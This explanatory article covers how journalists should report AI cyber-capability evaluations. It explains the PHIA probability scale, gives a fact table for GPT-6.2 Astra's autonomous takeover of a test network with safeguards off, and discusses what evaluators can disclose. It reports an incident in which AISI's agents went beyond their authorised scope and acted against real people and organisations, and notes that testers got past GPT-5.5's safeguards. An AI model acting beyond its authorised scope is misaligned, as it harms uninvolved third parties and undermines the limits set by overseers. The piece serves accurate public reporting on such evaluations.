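Official forecasts are easy to distort because people understand words such as "likely" differently. British intelligence assessments therefore use the PHIA (Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment) probability yardstick, in which each term stands for a fixed range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
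| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, says the agency's assessment team uses a scale of probability terms for every judgement or prediction it makes. The team thought AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It saw only a "realistic possibility" that the most capable states already held enough malicious software to train an AI model to write more. A journalist who used "could" for both would hide the difference between a near certainty and something a little less likely than not.

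A fixed scale also makes forecasters easier to hold to account. If an agency calls a hundred events "likely", between 55 and 75 of them should happen. The agency has been too cautious if nearly all of them happen and too alarmist if only a third do. Nobody can check this if "likely" means something different each time.

The official meaning of a word like "unlikely" can differ from the everyday one. In its 2026 annual review, NCSC judged that AI was "unlikely to fundamentally change" the goals of hostile actors. Many people would read that as "it won't", but on the official scale the word means a chance of about one in four to one in three. A report that states flatly that attackers' goals will stay the same therefore makes a different forecast.

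The scale is less helpful for the "possible – perhaps likely" in NCSC's post of 1 December, because "possible" is not one of the seven terms. If it stood for "realistic possibility", the whole phrase would cover probabilities from 40% to 75%. But this was a blog post, not a formal assessment, so the words may have their ordinary meaning. It is safest for journalists to quote the whole phrase, because shortening it to "likely" makes the forecast stronger than the one NCSC gave.

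### Which facts should a report include?

Eight facts would prevent most of these errors. The table gives them for GPT-6.2 Astra's test on Zero Energy.

| Fact | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | Pre-release version, tested 10–13 November 2026 |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Starting access | No login details, but access to protected internal systems because of a set-up error |
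| Defenders | Automatic security software, but no security team |
| Number of runs | 12, all successful |
| Median and best run | Median 15.4 hours and $168; best 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 |
| Earlier models on the same test | GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 finished runs; GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded |
| Kind of progress claimed | Behaviour that AISI had not seen in its ranges before; whether Sol could ever have solved the range is unknown |

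The lack of a security team and the disabled safeguards belong near the top of a story because they change what the result means for a reader's own employer. The cost is less urgent and can come later. There is little reason to leave out the number of runs, since it takes only a word or two and lets readers judge how much luck could have affected the result.

When a fact isn't available, such as the number of attempts Sol made on Zero Energy, a journalist should ask the evaluator and tell readers if there is no answer.

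### Zero Energy, rewritten

Constantin's headline was that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK's hardest AI hacking test in five hours. The opening paragraph described the break-in and gave the time and cost of the fastest run. A version based on the table might read:

> **OpenAI models repeatedly take over a well-protected test network, with no security team to stop them**
>
> A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, without human help, the UK's AI Security Institute said on Tuesday. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error let the model reach internal systems from the start. A typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours. An older model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that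 finished, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had not seen models do original security research in its tests before, though it said Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

This is much longer than Constantin's opening, and most editors would split it into two or three paragraphs. The headline leaves out "hardest" because it only means hardest among AISI's tests, and most readers don't know how hard the others were. The headline has no room for the safeguards, so the paragraph mentions them early.

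A reporter with space for only one sentence could write, "An AI model took control of a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, in a test with its safeguards off and no security team." This omits the head start and the comparison with older models, but readers would still get roughly the right idea.

### How much can evaluators disclose?

Journalists can only report what evaluators publish, and evaluators have to give outsiders enough detail to check a claim without helping attackers. Even a small disclosure can be useful. AISI's report on the July 2026 incident, in which its agents acted against real people and organisations, included some of the prompts it had given the agents. OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish any of their prompts when they disclosed similar incidents, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*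 (2026).

The prompts told the agents to imagine that they were security experts in a capture-the-flag contest. Bruce Schneier could use the prompts to check AISI's claim that the agents had gone beyond their authorised scope. He agreed with the claim, but added that the AI "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions". Nobody outside AISI could have made that distinction without seeing the prompts, which are of no obvious use to an attacker.

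In *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026), the consultancy Public Digital called the depth and clarity of the same incident report "phenomenal", but still warned readers to interpret the events carefully. A detailed report makes mistakes easier to catch, but it won't stop people from making them.

Much of the information needed to check these findings would not help anyone attack a network. This includes the model version, the token budget, the scoring rules, the number of runs that broke off and the number of attempts Sol made on Zero Energy.

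Evaluators can also disclose how serious a finding is while keeping the method secret. DigitalToday reported that testers needed about six hours to find a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI then issued a fix, but a configuration problem prevented a final check of whether it worked. The public can learn from this roughly how strong the safeguards were, and that some doubt remained about the fix, without learning the method.

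Whether to publish full transcripts is a harder question. They could show, for example, whether Sol ever tried to experiment, but they also record working attacks. Zorz reports that the models devised new techniques, and some of these might work on real software, even though the route through a fictional network may be useless elsewhere. Publishing the transcripts could also ruin the range for future tests, because later models might learn the solution from their training data.

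As a result, the public can check AISI's scores more easily than its most striking claim, that the models did original security research. AISI could let outside experts read the transcripts in confidence and publish their conclusions. CAISI, which already tests some models jointly with AISI, would be an obvious choice. The reviewers could answer specific questions, such as whether any step relied on a method nobody had described before. If the models found flaws in real products, AISI could release more detail once the makers had fixed them, as security researchers often do.
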